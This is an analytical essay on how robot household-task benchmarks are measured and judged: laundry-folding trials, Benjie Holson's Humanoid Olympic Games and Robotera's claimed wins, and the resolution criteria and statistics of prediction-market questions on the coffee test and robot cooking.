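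A time limit can change a success rate as much as the choice of garment. The *iFlyBot-VLA Technical Report* (2025), on another vision-language-action model, distinguishes folding flat clothes from folding crumpled ones and tests the robot on crumpled ones. The robot succeeded in nearly 90% of attempts, but with no overall time limit, because it sometimes had to flatten a garment several times. Some slow successes of this kind would be failures under Physical Intelligence's 200-second limit.

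Physical Intelligence also says that its robot folded new laundry items in a new home "for hours without interruptions", and Rivière and Denain put the number of new items at 50. This shows transfer to both new objects and a new room more clearly than any of the earlier results. But it doesn't show how often the robot folded items successfully, since a robot can fold one badly and carry on to the next without interruption.

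Speed varied even more than success. Rivière and Denain estimate that the robots from Physical Intelligence and Figure take about five times as long as a person to fold a towel. For Physical Intelligence's robot, they estimate at least ten times as long for jeans and about twenty times for an inside-out t-shirt. Their standard for basic laundry allows up to ten times as long, so the jeans are at the limit and the inside-out t-shirt is well past it.

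### Laundry shops and homes

Early in 2026, Physical Intelligence tested π0.6 with Weave Robotics, whose robot folded clothes at Sea Breeze Cleaners, a laundry shop. The robot ran autonomously 92% of the time, according to Physical Intelligence cofounder Sergey Levine, as reported in RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At that rate, it would need about 38 minutes of human help in an eight-hour shift.

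The 92% figure is the share of time Weave's robot worked autonomously, not the share of clothes it folded by itself. A robot that took two minutes over each garment and needed ten seconds of help with every one would be autonomous for about 92% of the time without finishing a single garment alone. Weave's robot presumably did much better than that, but the percentage doesn't show how many garments it folded without an intervention.

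For a business, the share of time may be the more useful number, because it determines how many robots one remote helper can look after. At 8% each, one person could in theory look after 12 robots, if no two needed help at the same moment. Remote help is an ordinary part of such work. In the same partner reports, one company credits Physical Intelligence's newer model with "less fatigue for our remote intervention team".

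Homes are harder for robots than shops because each one is different and nobody is on hand to keep the table clear. In August 2026 Weave was about to start delivering Isaac 1, a $7,999 home robot, according to 0dev.

The most thorough results from homes are Sunday's, published in July 2026. Its wheeled robot Memo, which had made espresso in the launch video, folded clothes on beds in homes that had supplied none of its training data for the task. The clothes started in a pile or basket, crumpled as they would be after drying. Memo autonomously folded an item and added it to the stack in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%), taking a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per item, including retries.

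Success rates for each type of garment were also high. Memo folded every pair of shorts and every polo shirt, 309 of 312 t-shirts, and 52 of 54 pairs of leggings. Blouses had the lowest rate, at 18 of 19. Sunday suspects that their light fabric gives the robot too few stable features to grip and line up, but one failure in 19 is too little evidence to tell.

Sunday took several precautions that most demonstrations lack. It fixed the scoring rules before the test, had a second person review every grade, and used one version of the model throughout. To study why the robot coped with new homes, its engineers also gave several models the same final training on folding but different amounts of broad training beforehand. They made 50 attempts in each condition. The model with no broad training succeeded in 96% of attempts in familiar settings but 14% in new ones. The model with the full amount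 succeeded every time in both.

The 96% and 14% are perhaps the most useful numbers in the write-up because they came from the same model. A company that tested only in its own laboratory would have concluded that the robot could fold laundry. Sunday's experiment suggests that broad training can largely prevent this drop in performance outside the laboratory.

The results still call for caution because Sunday chose the homes, ran the test and graded the results itself. It breaks the attempts down by garment, starting position and even the colour of the bed sheet, but not by home. The 785 attempts took place in five homes, and the same number spread over a hundred would be much stronger evidence. The company plans to put Memo into families' homes in a trial programme this autumn, where the laundry will not be limited to clothes agreed on beforehand.

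Outside tests exist, but they use easier tasks and cheaper equipment. In the LeHome Challenge, which 62 teams entered in 2026, each garment started flat on a table. The organisers' training data left out half of the garments used in the simulation round. The organisers' software scored each fold as pass or fail by measuring distances between points on the cloth. Larchenko won with 79.63%, about six points ahead of the second-placed team.

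Larchenko's 80% shows what a strong entrant achieved when someone else chose the garments and set the pass mark. It does not establish that the true state of the art is 80% rather than 99%, because he worked with simulated cloth and an inexpensive type of arm, while Sunday has its own robot and far more data. Larchenko came second in the final, which used real robots, but it awarded points for partial success, such as folding one sleeve, so its rankings cannot be converted into a success rate.

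### What counts as laundry

The results cover at least six tasks. The table gives the strongest evidence for each, nearly all of it from the companies that built the robots.

| Task | What the robot has to do | What robots have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Identical towels or napkins | Repeat the same folds on the same kind of item | Paid work at scale: more than 200,000 towels, 99% acceptable (Dyna) |
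| A t-shirt that starts flat | Fold it, with no flattening first | 97% on one familiar shirt (Physical Intelligence) |
| A crumpled t-shirt | Find the edges, flatten the shirt, then fold it | 95% at a fixed table, shorts included (Physical Intelligence); 99% in new homes (Sunday) |
| An inside-out shirt | Turn it the right way, then fold it | Done, but about 20 times slower than a person (Physical Intelligence) |
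| A mixed basket | Recognise each garment and fold it accordingly | 99.1% per item across nine types of garment in new homes (Sunday) |
| The whole chore | Collect, sort, wash, dry, fold and put away | Separate parts, including one run from dryer to folded stack (Physical Intelligence) |

Sunday's mixed-basket test left out socks, bras and underwear because people usually pair, sort or hang them instead of folding them. Its nine categories also included no towels or sheets. These exclusions are sensible for a folding test, but a real basket contains all of these items, so a person would still have to deal with them. Stern wanted her t-shirt robot to sort socks as well.

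A success rate per item also overstates how often the robot would finish a whole load without a mistake. If Memo folds each item successfully 99.1% of the time and failures are independent, it would fold 30 items without a failure about 76% of the time. At 95% per item, the figure would be 21%. This standard is relevant if someone has to come and help after a failure, but it is harsh if the only result is a bad fold, which matters little to most people. At Memo's average speed, the 30 items would take about 70 minutes.

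People also disagree about how to fold. Stern's robot folded t-shirts a little differently from the way she does, which she found acceptable. Sunday reports that four copies of its model each learned a new folding technique from a single demonstration and then used it on a garment not included in that training. If wider tests confirm this, an owner could show the robot how the household likes its shirts folded.

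Inside-out clothes are a separate problem because the robot has to work inside the garment, where the cameras see little. Sunday has filmed Memo turning trousers inside out but has not tested this the way it tested folding. One of Holson's challenges is to turn an inside-out dress shirt the right way out and hang it up.

Doing laundry from start to finish remains far less tested than folding. The Verge's *We tried to get humanoid robots to do the laundry* reports that nearly every company with a household robot at the CES trade show in January 2026 claimed its robot could handle laundry. The article lists the steps as collecting, sorting, loading, unloading, folding and carrying, and describes laundry as a job that robots have not mastered. The household contest at the Beijing games gave more points for washing and hanging laundry than for folding it.

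Folding is a convenient first task because a robot can redo a bad fold. Mistakes in the steps before folding can also be permanent, such as shrinking a wool jumper in a hot wash or dyeing the sheets with a red sock. To avoid them, a robot would have to read care labels or recognise its owner's clothes, and be right nearly every time. As of early October 2026, no company appears to have published a series of trials covering the whole process, from a full laundry basket to clothes put away in a drawer.

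## The Humanoid Olympic Games

Folding suited robots' abilities in 2025, so the roboticist Benjie Holson looked for chores that were a worse fit. That September, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* set robotics teams fifteen tasks in five events, with a bronze, a silver and a gold medal for each event. The first World Humanoid Robot Games had just disappointed Holson, because he thought people cared more about robots doing chores than kickboxing. His wife filmed him doing the tasks in a silver bodysuit, and he offered to mail real medals to the winners.

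### Fifteen chores that were supposed to need touch

Holson started from the method most teams were already using, which was to train a model on hundreds of teleoperated recordings of one activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds. He saw four weaknesses in it. The operator could not feel how hard the robot was pushing, so the model learned little about force from the recordings. The operator could do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. Robot hands had almost no sense of touch. Judging from videos, he guessed that the robots were accurate only to within 1 to 3 centimetres.

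A robot can fold a t-shirt despite all four weaknesses. Holson picked chores where he expected at least one of them to matter.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push through a door with a round knob | Push through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Pull open a self-closing door with a lever handle and go through |
| Laundry | Fold a t-shirt that starts inside out | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt |
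| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Turn a key in a lock |
| Fingertips | Roll up a pair of socks | Use a dog poop bag | Peel an orange by hand |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Wash peanut butter off the robot's own gripper | Scrub a greasy pan |

Doors are difficult because the robot has to grip and twist hard, but its hand tends to slip off unless it pulls along the door's arc. The robot also has to keep a self-closing pull door open while it goes through. Holson once programmed a robot to do this, but the robot took over four minutes and needed a special doorstop.

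For the key task, someone drops a ring with at least two keys and a keychain into the robot's hand. The robot must work the right key into position without putting the keys down. For the shirt task, the robot must hang an unbuttoned dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, fixing the sleeve and fastening at least one button. Buttons are hard for robots to handle, and it is hard to build a strong, dexterous hand that fits inside a sleeve.

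These conditions are much more exact than those of the coffee test. The window needs three good sprays and no ugly streaks, and the peanut butter jar has to start and end closed. To win, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. The first robot to do a task won its medal, and a later one could take the medal only by being at least 25% faster.

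None of the rules required a success rate, so a robot could win by succeeding once on camera.

Holson meant the list partly as a prediction. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he said he had expected robots to win some bronze medals in the first month or two, silver and gold medals over the next six months, and the hardest ones after a year to eighteen months. He had been less hopeful about the dress shirt, which he estimated in his original post was 3 to 10 years away.

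### Physical Intelligence's entry

IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October 2025, for a robot that got through the round-knob door in 18 seconds. The company Sunday, which makes the home robot Memo, won the bronze for rolling socks. On December 22, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done most of the other tasks.

Scientific American counts 11 tasks, while Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, counts 10. The difference seems to be the orange, which the robot peeled with a tool. Without it, the company's report covers 10 tasks: one door, two laundry tasks, all three tool tasks, the dog bag and all three wet tasks.

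The company used no special method beyond fine-tuning, and most tasks required less than nine hours of new data. Turning a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of recordings, according to Understanding AI. The researchers told Holson they had also peeled many oranges.

The hardware surprised Holson most. He had assumed that spreading peanut butter would need force feedback, that handling keys and socks would need hands with many fingers, and that a robot washing its own gripper would have to be built to get wet. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as writing, "I was wrong on all those counts." The robots had simple two-fingered grippers and no force sensors.

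The robots seem to have judged force from camera images. A camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, shows their rubber bending as they grip something. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera also shows the knife pressing into the bread. Holson told Scientific American that this worked far better than he had expected. But the dog bag covers the gripper during use and blocks the wrist camera's view, according to company posts copied by LunarCrush, a site that tracks social media. Figure's Helix 02 system, which came out soon afterwards, uses touch sensors as well as cameras in the palms.

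The robots' success rate averaged 52%, and their task progress averaged 72%. These two numbers also give a rough idea of how the failures went. Successful attempts account for 52 of the 72 points, so the remaining 20 must come from the 48% of attempts that failed:

(72 − 52) ÷ 48 ≈ 0.42.

Failed attempts therefore got a little over 40% of the way through the task on average. Many of the failures must have come fairly early rather than at the last step.

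Physical Intelligence acknowledged that the robots were often inconsistent and said it could have done more to raise the success rate. It had recently used reinforcement learning to make other tasks faster and more reliable, but it relied on fine-tuning for the Olympics entry. Understanding AI reports that the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task, so the slowest were close to Holson's limit.

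### What the baseline shows

The company's comparison model, or *baseline*, was the ordinary vision-language model without the earlier robot training. It had a 0% success rate and averaged 9% task progress, which would be about one step per attempt on a chore with ten equal steps.

This rules out the least impressive explanation of the result, that a few hours of demonstrations could teach any large model to make a sandwich. The baseline could presumably recognize bread and knives, but that helped it little.

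The contribution of the earlier robot training is less clear. It might have taught general skills, such as how to grip an object and what to do when it slips, or it might have included chores similar to these. Physical Intelligence says that no earlier robotic system had demonstrated the tasks, but a model trained to wipe tables would already have most of the skills needed to wipe a counter. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to remove the most similar chores from the earlier training and repeat the test.

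In Sunday's folding experiment, a model with no broad training still did well in familiar settings, probably because it had much more practice at its one chore. If so, the two results don't conflict, and broad training matters most when a team has little data for the task itself or when the robot has to work somewhere new.

Physical Intelligence ran these tests itself, but it didn't choose the tasks. That makes the result more informative than most company demonstrations, because a company that chooses its own tasks can leave out the ones its robot fails at.

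### Which attempts counted

Physical Intelligence's robot could not peel an orange with its gripper alone, so it used a sharper tool. Holson's rules ban external tools, so the company called this a rule violation and did not count the task as a success. The task was still hard because the robot had to keep track of which parts it had peeled and avoid damaging the fruit.

The key task was harder to judge. In the original task a person hands over the keys, but the company's robot picked its key up from a table. This removes some of the difficulty, because the robot can choose its grip instead of coping with however the key lands. In January 2026, Holson listed the medals that were still open in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including one for a version of the key task in which the key drops into one gripper and the robot unlocks the door without using the other. The original wording had not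 banned using a second hand, so he seems to have let the gold medal stand and added a stricter task.

Holson's rules left open whether the robot had to be able to move around. He wrote "mobile(?)" and asked his readers to vote on it. Physical Intelligence used fixed arms for some tasks and argued that a mobile base would not make those tasks any harder. That is mostly right for a chore like peeling an orange, where the robot stands still anyway. But a mobile robot has to park within reach of the table and will stop in a slightly different place each time, a problem fixed arms don't have. The company did repeat the key task on a mobile robot. Holson evidently accepted the fixed arms, because his list of open medals omits the tasks the company did with them, except for the orange and the stricter key task.

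The list also includes the dress shirt, which Physical Intelligence did not attempt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. The other unclaimed medal was the silver for doors, an easier task that the company had skipped in favor of the gold-medal door.

By Holson's count, teams had won 12 of the 15 medals within about three months, roughly 15 months sooner than he had expected. The three medals not yet won included the one for the dress shirt, the only task he had expected to take a long time.

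The medals are also only a rough guide to difficulty. Physical Intelligence thought making the sandwich, a silver-medal task, was harder than using the key, a gold-medal task.

### The second set

Holson responded with fifteen harder tasks. The first set had mostly tested whether a robot could do the tasks without touch or fine finger control. The second set adds speed, strength, longer chores and working with a person.

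| Task | Medal | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away | Bronze | Fast reactions, which no task in the first set required |
| Cook an egg sunny-side up and put it on a plate | Silver | Many steps, with a runny yolk that can break at the end |
| Separate the yolk from the white using the shell | Gold | Handling a fragile object that many people also struggle with |
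| Clean up a large ketchup spill | Bronze | A result that a viewer can check: no residue |
| Hammer a nail flush with the wood | Silver | A very strong grip combined with a fast swing |
| Wind up a yo-yo and throw it | Gold | Fiddly winding, then a flick that rolls the yo-yo off the hand |
| Make a bed | Bronze | Reach and strength, while moving around the room |
| Put on a fitted sheet | Silver | More force and precision than making the bed |
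| Put a duvet into its cover | Gold | A large, awkward piece of cloth that is hard for people too |
| Open a granola bar | Bronze | Finger skills that preschool children are still learning |
| Turn to page 67 of a paperback held in the hand | Silver | Reading page numbers while turning pages |
| Sort a poker hand | Gold | Rearranging cards without showing them to an opponent |
| Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Bronze | Cooperation, plus opening the door with full hands |
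| Take out the trash | Silver | A long route with a door, steps or a ramp, and a gate |
| Get into a car and buckle up | Gold | Fitting the whole robot into a tight space |

Several readers complained that the cleaning tasks in the first set rewarded a robot for waving a sponge around, whether or not anything got clean. Holson addresses this in the ketchup spill task by requiring the robot to leave no ketchup on the counter.

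Some of the tasks are hard for people as well. Holson can slide an egg onto a plate without breaking the yolk only about two times out of three, and he needed a second take to film the fitted sheet because he kept starting with the wrong corner. In 2018, a colleague suggested the duvet cover as the ultimate manipulation challenge. A robot has 46 minutes to do it, ten times as long as a person takes, and several robots may work together.

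Even the long chores are short by the standards of human work. The fried egg and trash chores are on the list because they have many steps, but Understanding AI points out that neither took longer than five minutes. Current models have trouble keeping track of what they have already done over longer periods. Physical Intelligence's latest model can keep up to 15 minutes in memory by compressing its earlier observations into text.

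Holson also dropped the original rule against speeding up videos, though they still have to be uncut. He joked in a footnote that getting robot companies to post videos at normal speed was an impossible challenge.

Allowing sped-up footage is sensible for the duvet cover, since few people would watch 46 minutes of it, but it makes the time limit harder to check. Viewers can work out how long the robot took only if the company states how much it sped up the video or if the video shows a clock.

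### Robotera's claim

In April 2026 a Chinese company, Robotera, claimed to have beaten Physical Intelligence on three tasks from the first set. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), which translates the company's name differently, reported that its robot had peeled an orange without tools, used a key and turned a sock inside out. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives more detail:

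| Task | Robotera | Physical Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Peel an orange | 1 min 47 s, by hand | 2 min 46 s, with a tool |
| Use a key | 49 s | 66 s |
| Turn a sock inside out | 1 min 4 s, from 120 examples | 30% slower by Robotera's account, from 176 examples |

The orange is the most important of the three, because its medal was still open and a tool-free peel is exactly what Holson had asked for. For the key and the sock, Robotera had to be at least 25% faster. If that means taking 25% less time, the key run had to finish in 49.5 seconds or less, and it qualified by half a second. A margin that small between two single runs is very weak evidence of which robot is better with keys. It is unclear from either account whether the robot did the stricter one-handed version.

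Machine Heart credits the speed partly to software that plans the next movements before the current ones have finished, which lets the robot correct itself sooner. This is plausible, but the account gives no success rates. It also names Physical Intelligence's model as π\*0.6, the version trained with reinforcement learning, although the company attributes its entry to fine-tuning. All the figures are best treated as Robotera's own claims. Holson does not appear to have published a ruling on them.

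Nobody seems to have won a medal in the second round. Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of the tasks more than seven months after Holson published them, and none seems to have followed by early October 2026. Solutions to the first set came much sooner, so the new tasks are probably harder, as Holson intended. But Physical Intelligence won ten of the twelve medals in the first round, for work that it said was not a focused research project, so the lack of medals in the second round could partly mean that the company hasn't tried again.

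### From 15 years to six

Holson told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but the results changed his estimate to at least six. He had expected a much longer wait before a robot could do anything useful in a human space, even in a demonstration.

He expects the step from demonstration to product to be slow. He compares it to Waymo, which had cars driving on roads in 2009 but did not sell him a ride until 2024. He names reliability and safety as the remaining obstacles. A humanoid on legs uses a lot of energy to stay upright and falls over if it loses power, so he prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base, which avoid much of the safety problem.

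He warns that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail if the table, lighting or sock changed. He estimates that each step towards coping with such changes takes about ten times as much data. At that rate, the eight hours of sock recordings would become 80 hours (two weeks of full-time work) after one step and 800 hours (twenty weeks) after two.

Some companies say they have dealt with part of this. Pete Florence, who runs the robotics company Generalist, told Understanding AI that coping with a new background is "basically" solved, at least for his company. In August 2026 Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from a single human demonstration, and Skild AI made a similar claim soon afterwards. Sunday's robot also folded clothes in unfamiliar homes, on bed sheets of various colours.

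If these claims hold up, the table and the lighting are less of a problem than when Holson gave the interview, but the sock may still be one. Florence's own example of an unsolved problem is a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given a backpack with buckles.

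## Prediction-market questions about coffee and cooking

Holson judged his own games, so when the key attempt was doubtful he could add a stricter task. Forecasting platforms have less freedom because their users commit to a probability months or years ahead and want to know beforehand what will count.

A prediction-market question names an event and a deadline, and users estimate how likely the event is to happen by the deadline. The question's *resolution criteria* are the written conditions that decide the outcome. When the deadline arrives, or the event seems to have happened, somebody compares the evidence with the criteria and settles the question as YES or NO.

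On the platform Manifold, users trade with play money called mana, written Ṁ. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the question settles as YES and nothing otherwise. If shares cost Ṁ0.73, a trader who believes the chance is 85% expects to profit, and their buying pushes the price up. The price therefore serves as the market's probability. The user who created a question usually settles it and may also trade on it, which creates a conflict of interest. The creator of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* planned to settle by "general consensus" and for that reason promised not to bet.

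On Metaculus, another platform, forecasters enter probabilities instead of trading shares, and they earn points for accuracy. The site combines their forecasts into a community prediction, and its administrators settle the question.

### The coffee criteria, clause by clause

Manifold has several markets on the coffee test, with different deadlines but apparently the same criteria. Matthew Barnett seems to have written them, since his username appears in the address of one. *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's "The Coffee Test"* has a deadline of January 1, 2029. It resolves to YES if someone has "publicly and credibly documented" a robot doing four things.

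First, the robot has to enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen and move around autonomously, avoiding obstacles and adapting to different lighting and surfaces. The person settling the market has to decide whether a home counts as unfamiliar if the team scanned its rooms the day before, or rented it and it resembles the homes in the robot's training data. The word "autonomously" applies only to navigation, so the criteria, read literally, would allow a robot to find the kitchen by itself and then make the coffee by teleoperation. A sensible person settling the market would presumably reject this, because the background text describes a test for autonomous robots.

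The second clause requires the robot to recognise and handle "various" tools and ingredients, such as coffee makers, filters, grinders, kettles, beans and water. Few kitchens have all of these, and one with a pod machine may have neither filters nor a grinder. The robot would probably need several kitchens if every item is required, but pressing a button on a pod machine might be enough if the items are only examples.

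The third clause has the same problem. It requires the robot to follow a logical order of steps and adjust to variations in equipment, which is hard to show with one coffee machine. A trader on Manifold's market about when a robot will pass the test (*In what year will a robot be created that is capable of…*) worried about this. The trader wanted the robot to also recognise an AeroPress or a French press and ask which method the owner preferred, and hoped for several tests in several homes, which the criteria don't require.

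The fourth clause requires the robot to complete "The Coffee Test", which is circular, and to produce a properly prepared cup within 20 minutes. Whoever judges the preparation will probably not taste the coffee. The workshop's rules had no time limit. The criteria describe 20 minutes as comparable to an average person's time, which seems generous for someone with a pod machine, but a robot working at a fifth of human speed could easily miss the limit.

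Someone must also publish a report on the robot's design, capabilities and performance, including how long it took, and a peer-reviewed journal or relevant media outlet must cover the result. No independent observer has to be present, so a company's blog post and one news story about it would arguably satisfy both conditions.

The criteria's most important omission is the number of attempts. If a robot can make coffee in only one unfamiliar home out of twenty, its makers would still have about a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 visits (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51), and they could publish only that visit. The criteria also don't mention interventions, whereas the workshop's rules banned physical help.

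### Prices set by a few traders

The prices below come from saved copies of the markets, so they are snapshots and not a continuous record.

| Deadline | Price | Traders | Date of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 56% | 18 | November 2, 2025 |
| Before 2029 | 73% | 22 | May 9, 2026 |
| Before 2030 | 80% | 14 | April 2025 |
| Before 2035 | 92% | 8 | January 2025 |

The 73% forecast is based on very little trading, only about Ṁ1,800 by May 2026. Manifold gives each new user Ṁ1,000, so two newcomers could have accounted for nearly all of it. The earlier copy on Manifold shows about Ṁ1,400 of trading, so the probability rose 17 percentage points while four more traders joined and users traded about another Ṁ400.

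The markets' probabilities were also inconsistent. In April 2025 the price on Manifold implied an 80% chance of a pass before 2030. Three months later, traders in the Manifold market on the exact year gave 38% to 2025–2027 and 33% to 2028–2030, for a total of 71% by the end of 2030. This was a lower probability for a later deadline. Opinions may have changed during those three months. But traders in a well-funded market would profit from closing such a gap, and here they had little to gain. One user asked why the price jumped so much between the 2029 and 2030 markets and apparently got no answer.

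The comments suggest what traders were reacting to. One user linked to a video from a robotics company called MindOn. Another cited SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that acts in virtual 3D worlds, and thought it should make people more optimistic about the coffee test. A third linked to a product launched that day and expected a robot to pass in 2026, but someone pointed out in reply that the company was still collecting training data in its first customers' homes. These comments offer some evidence about whether robots are improving, but none describes a robot making coffee in a stranger's house.

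In his July 2026 commentary, Gunz gives a much later median expert prediction of 2034. That prediction is for a stricter test, in which the robot has to make coffee without mistakes in three unfamiliar places as complex as an ordinary home. He doesn't name the survey, so the date deserves little weight.

### Can a human pass the coffee test?

Another Manifold user copied the criteria and replaced the robot with a person. *Will a human be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's "The Coffee Test"* has a deadline of 2040. According to its background text, no human has yet demonstrated a pass. The question resolves YES only if someone publishes a report on the human's "design, capabilities, and performance" and a journal or news outlet covers it.

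People pass this test when they stay with friends and get up first. Yet the market's probability was only 73% in April 2025 and 76% in July, with 23 traders. The April copy also showed the corresponding robot market on Manifold at 91%, which implied that a robot was more likely than a human to pass by 2040.

This claim is absurd if it is about ability, but quite reasonable if it is about what gets documented. A robotics company has every reason to report the first time its robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar house, while hardly anyone would write a report on a house guest making coffee.

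The missing 24 points are only a rough measure of the effect of the documentation rules. Some traders were surely joking, the creator kept the right to use discretion, "possibly in consultation with experts", and few people will tie up mana for 15 years to correct a joke. But nobody doubts that humans can make coffee, so the shortfall has nothing to do with ability.

The robot markets use the same documentation clauses, so their prices reflect some of the same doubt. The title is about whether someone will create a capable robot, but only a documented performance counts. If a company has a capable robot in 2028 but rents it to warehouses and never has it make coffee, the market settles as NO.

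### From Marcus's challenge to the cook question

A question about cooking takes the opposite approach and requires far more proof. It comes from an argument about AGI that began at the end of May 2022, when Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. The next day the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it.

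He listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on.
- Read a novel and answer questions about it reliably.
- Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
- Convert mathematicians' written proofs into a form that software can check.

Musk would win if AI managed at least three. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three.

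Marcus presented the cooking task as an extension of Wozniak's coffee test. Elsewhere in the letter he argues that a general household robot is much harder to build than a self-driving car, because roads are designed similarly from town to town, while every home is different and has its own hazards. He had adapted the list from one that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had just written for someone working with the forecasting platform Metaculus.

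Within days, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa had matched the original stake and other supporters had brought the total to $500,000, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) recount in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*. Ben Goertzel, who had helped popularise the coffee test, thought the five tasks would be a sign of real progress. Musk didn't reply, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) described the bet as purely hypothetical.

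"Competent" and "arbitrary" are as vague as anything in the coffee test. Barnett, in *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, the Metaculus version, replaced them with numbers. The same person thus seems to have written both the loose coffee criteria and these:

| | Coffee markets | Cook question |
|---|---|---|
| Place | One unfamiliar home | At least three kitchens not seen in training |
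| Task | One cup of coffee | At least 20 dishes from an ordinary cookbook, each with three or more ingredients and some real preparation |
| Reliability | One success | A failure rate of at most 1% |
| Time to learn the kitchen | Not mentioned | Up to a week |
| Speed | 20 minutes | At most 130% of a professional cook's average time |

An attempt fails unless the robot ends up with the food it set out to make, in an "edible and familiar" form. The food is allowed to be mediocre. Heating assembled ingredients in a microwave doesn't count as preparation.

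The week of learning is generous, since a human guest could be expected to find the saucepans much sooner. The time limit for cooking is much less generous. If a professional takes 40 minutes to make a dish, the robot has 52. Holson gives robots ten times as long as a person, which would be 6 hours and 40 minutes for the same dish. The cook question's limit is strict so that the food doesn't go cold or stale. If no published times exist, the site's users are supposed to ask professional cooks for estimates.

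The criteria still leave a lot for the administrators to decide. They could mean 20 dishes in total or 20 in each kitchen. They don't specify whether an intervention counts as a failure, or how many attempts to use when calculating the failure rate. They also don't explicitly forbid teleoperation, although the title refers to an AI.

In October 2024 the Metaculus community prediction was 27%, from 296 forecasters. In December it was 26%, from 308 forecasters, with a range of 12% to 54%. Another copy on Metaculus, probably from around the same time, shows a mean of 33.5%, so a minority must have been much more optimistic than the median forecaster.

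Manifold has a small market that resolves the same way as the Metaculus question. It stood at 28% with 11 traders in May 2025, and at 24% with 12 traders by September 2025 (Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*). None of these forecasts reflects anything robots did in 2026.

Metaculus forecasters were far more confident about Marcus's other tasks. In October 2024 they gave 88% to the code and 83% to the proofs. By January 2025 the figure for the proofs was 90%, according to the list of similar questions in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The novel was at 99%, and the chance that more than two of the five tasks would be achieved before 2030 was 96%, so they expected Marcus to be wrong even if the cooking task was not achieved.

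Cooking differs from the other four tasks because it requires physical ability as well as understanding, and a robot that fails at it may lack only the physical ability. The LessWrong post *Can Claude teach me to make coffee* separates the two by having a person do the physical work while a language model gives the instructions. A commenter who repeated this at home reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview made no real mistakes. Claude did worse for someone else, repeatedly directing them to a button that wasn't the power button and then suggesting they tell the owner that the espresso machine was broken. These tests of models from late 2025 were informal, but they suggest that knowing how to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen was already a smaller obstacle than physically making it.

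### Three hundred dinners

The cook question asks for at least 20 dishes and a failure rate of at most 1%, but 20 dishes can't show that a robot is that reliable. If a robot fails a share *p* of the time and its failures are independent, the chance that it cooks *n* dishes without any failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a perfect run, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5%. For 20 dishes:

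(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

Twenty perfect dishes show only that the failure rate is below about 14%. A robot that ruins one dish in twenty, five times the permitted rate, would still make 20 perfect dishes in a row about 36% of the time.

To bring the limit down to 1%, the run has to be long enough that 0.99ⁿ falls to 0.05:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the robot needs 299 dishes without a failure.

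Dividing three by the number of perfect attempts gives a quick approximation, which is 1% for 300 dishes. A single failure raises the requirement to 473 dishes, and two failures raise it to 628.

A good robot could also miss this standard by bad luck. If its true failure rate were 0.5%, half of what the question allows, it would get through 299 dishes without a failure only about 22% of the time. Its makers would have to plan to test many more dishes or have a robot with a failure rate far below 1%.

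The trial would be laborious even if everything went well. Cooking each of 20 dishes five times in each of three kitchens means making 300 meals. At 52 minutes each, they would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, plus up to three weeks for the robot to learn the kitchens. Someone would also have to buy the ingredients, wash up, and check that each meal was the intended dish.

Sunday's folding trial is a useful comparison because it was unusually large. Memo failed 7 of 785 attempts, or 0.9%. The 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 1.7%, so even that trial would not establish a rate below 1%.

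Even three hundred dishes would barely test whether a robot can cook in an "arbitrary" kitchen, because they would come from only three kitchens. Suppose a robot works perfectly in some kitchens and not at all in others. Success in three randomly chosen kitchens shows, at 95% confidence, only that it works in more than 37% of all kitchens (0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37). If a company picks the kitchens itself, its success supports an even weaker conclusion. The 37% calculation also applies to the three flawless cups in the test that Gunz describes.

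### A question that nobody can settle

The administrators would probably not insist on 299 dishes. The criteria give them discretion, and they might accept 20 good dishes in a thorough independent test, or the sales records of a robot already cooking in thousands of homes. A forecaster has to guess how lenient they would be. Someone who expects them to count 20 good dishes out of 20 as a 0% failure rate should give a much higher probability than someone who expects them to require a statistically adequate sample.

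The forecast for a strict question therefore combines the probability that a robot will be good enough with the probability that someone will prove it in time. If forecasters thought there was a 50% chance of a capable robot before 2030, and a 50% chance that someone would test it properly, they would arrive at 25%, about the actual forecast. They would also arrive at about 25% if they were certain that a capable robot would be tested but saw only a 25% chance of one being built in time.

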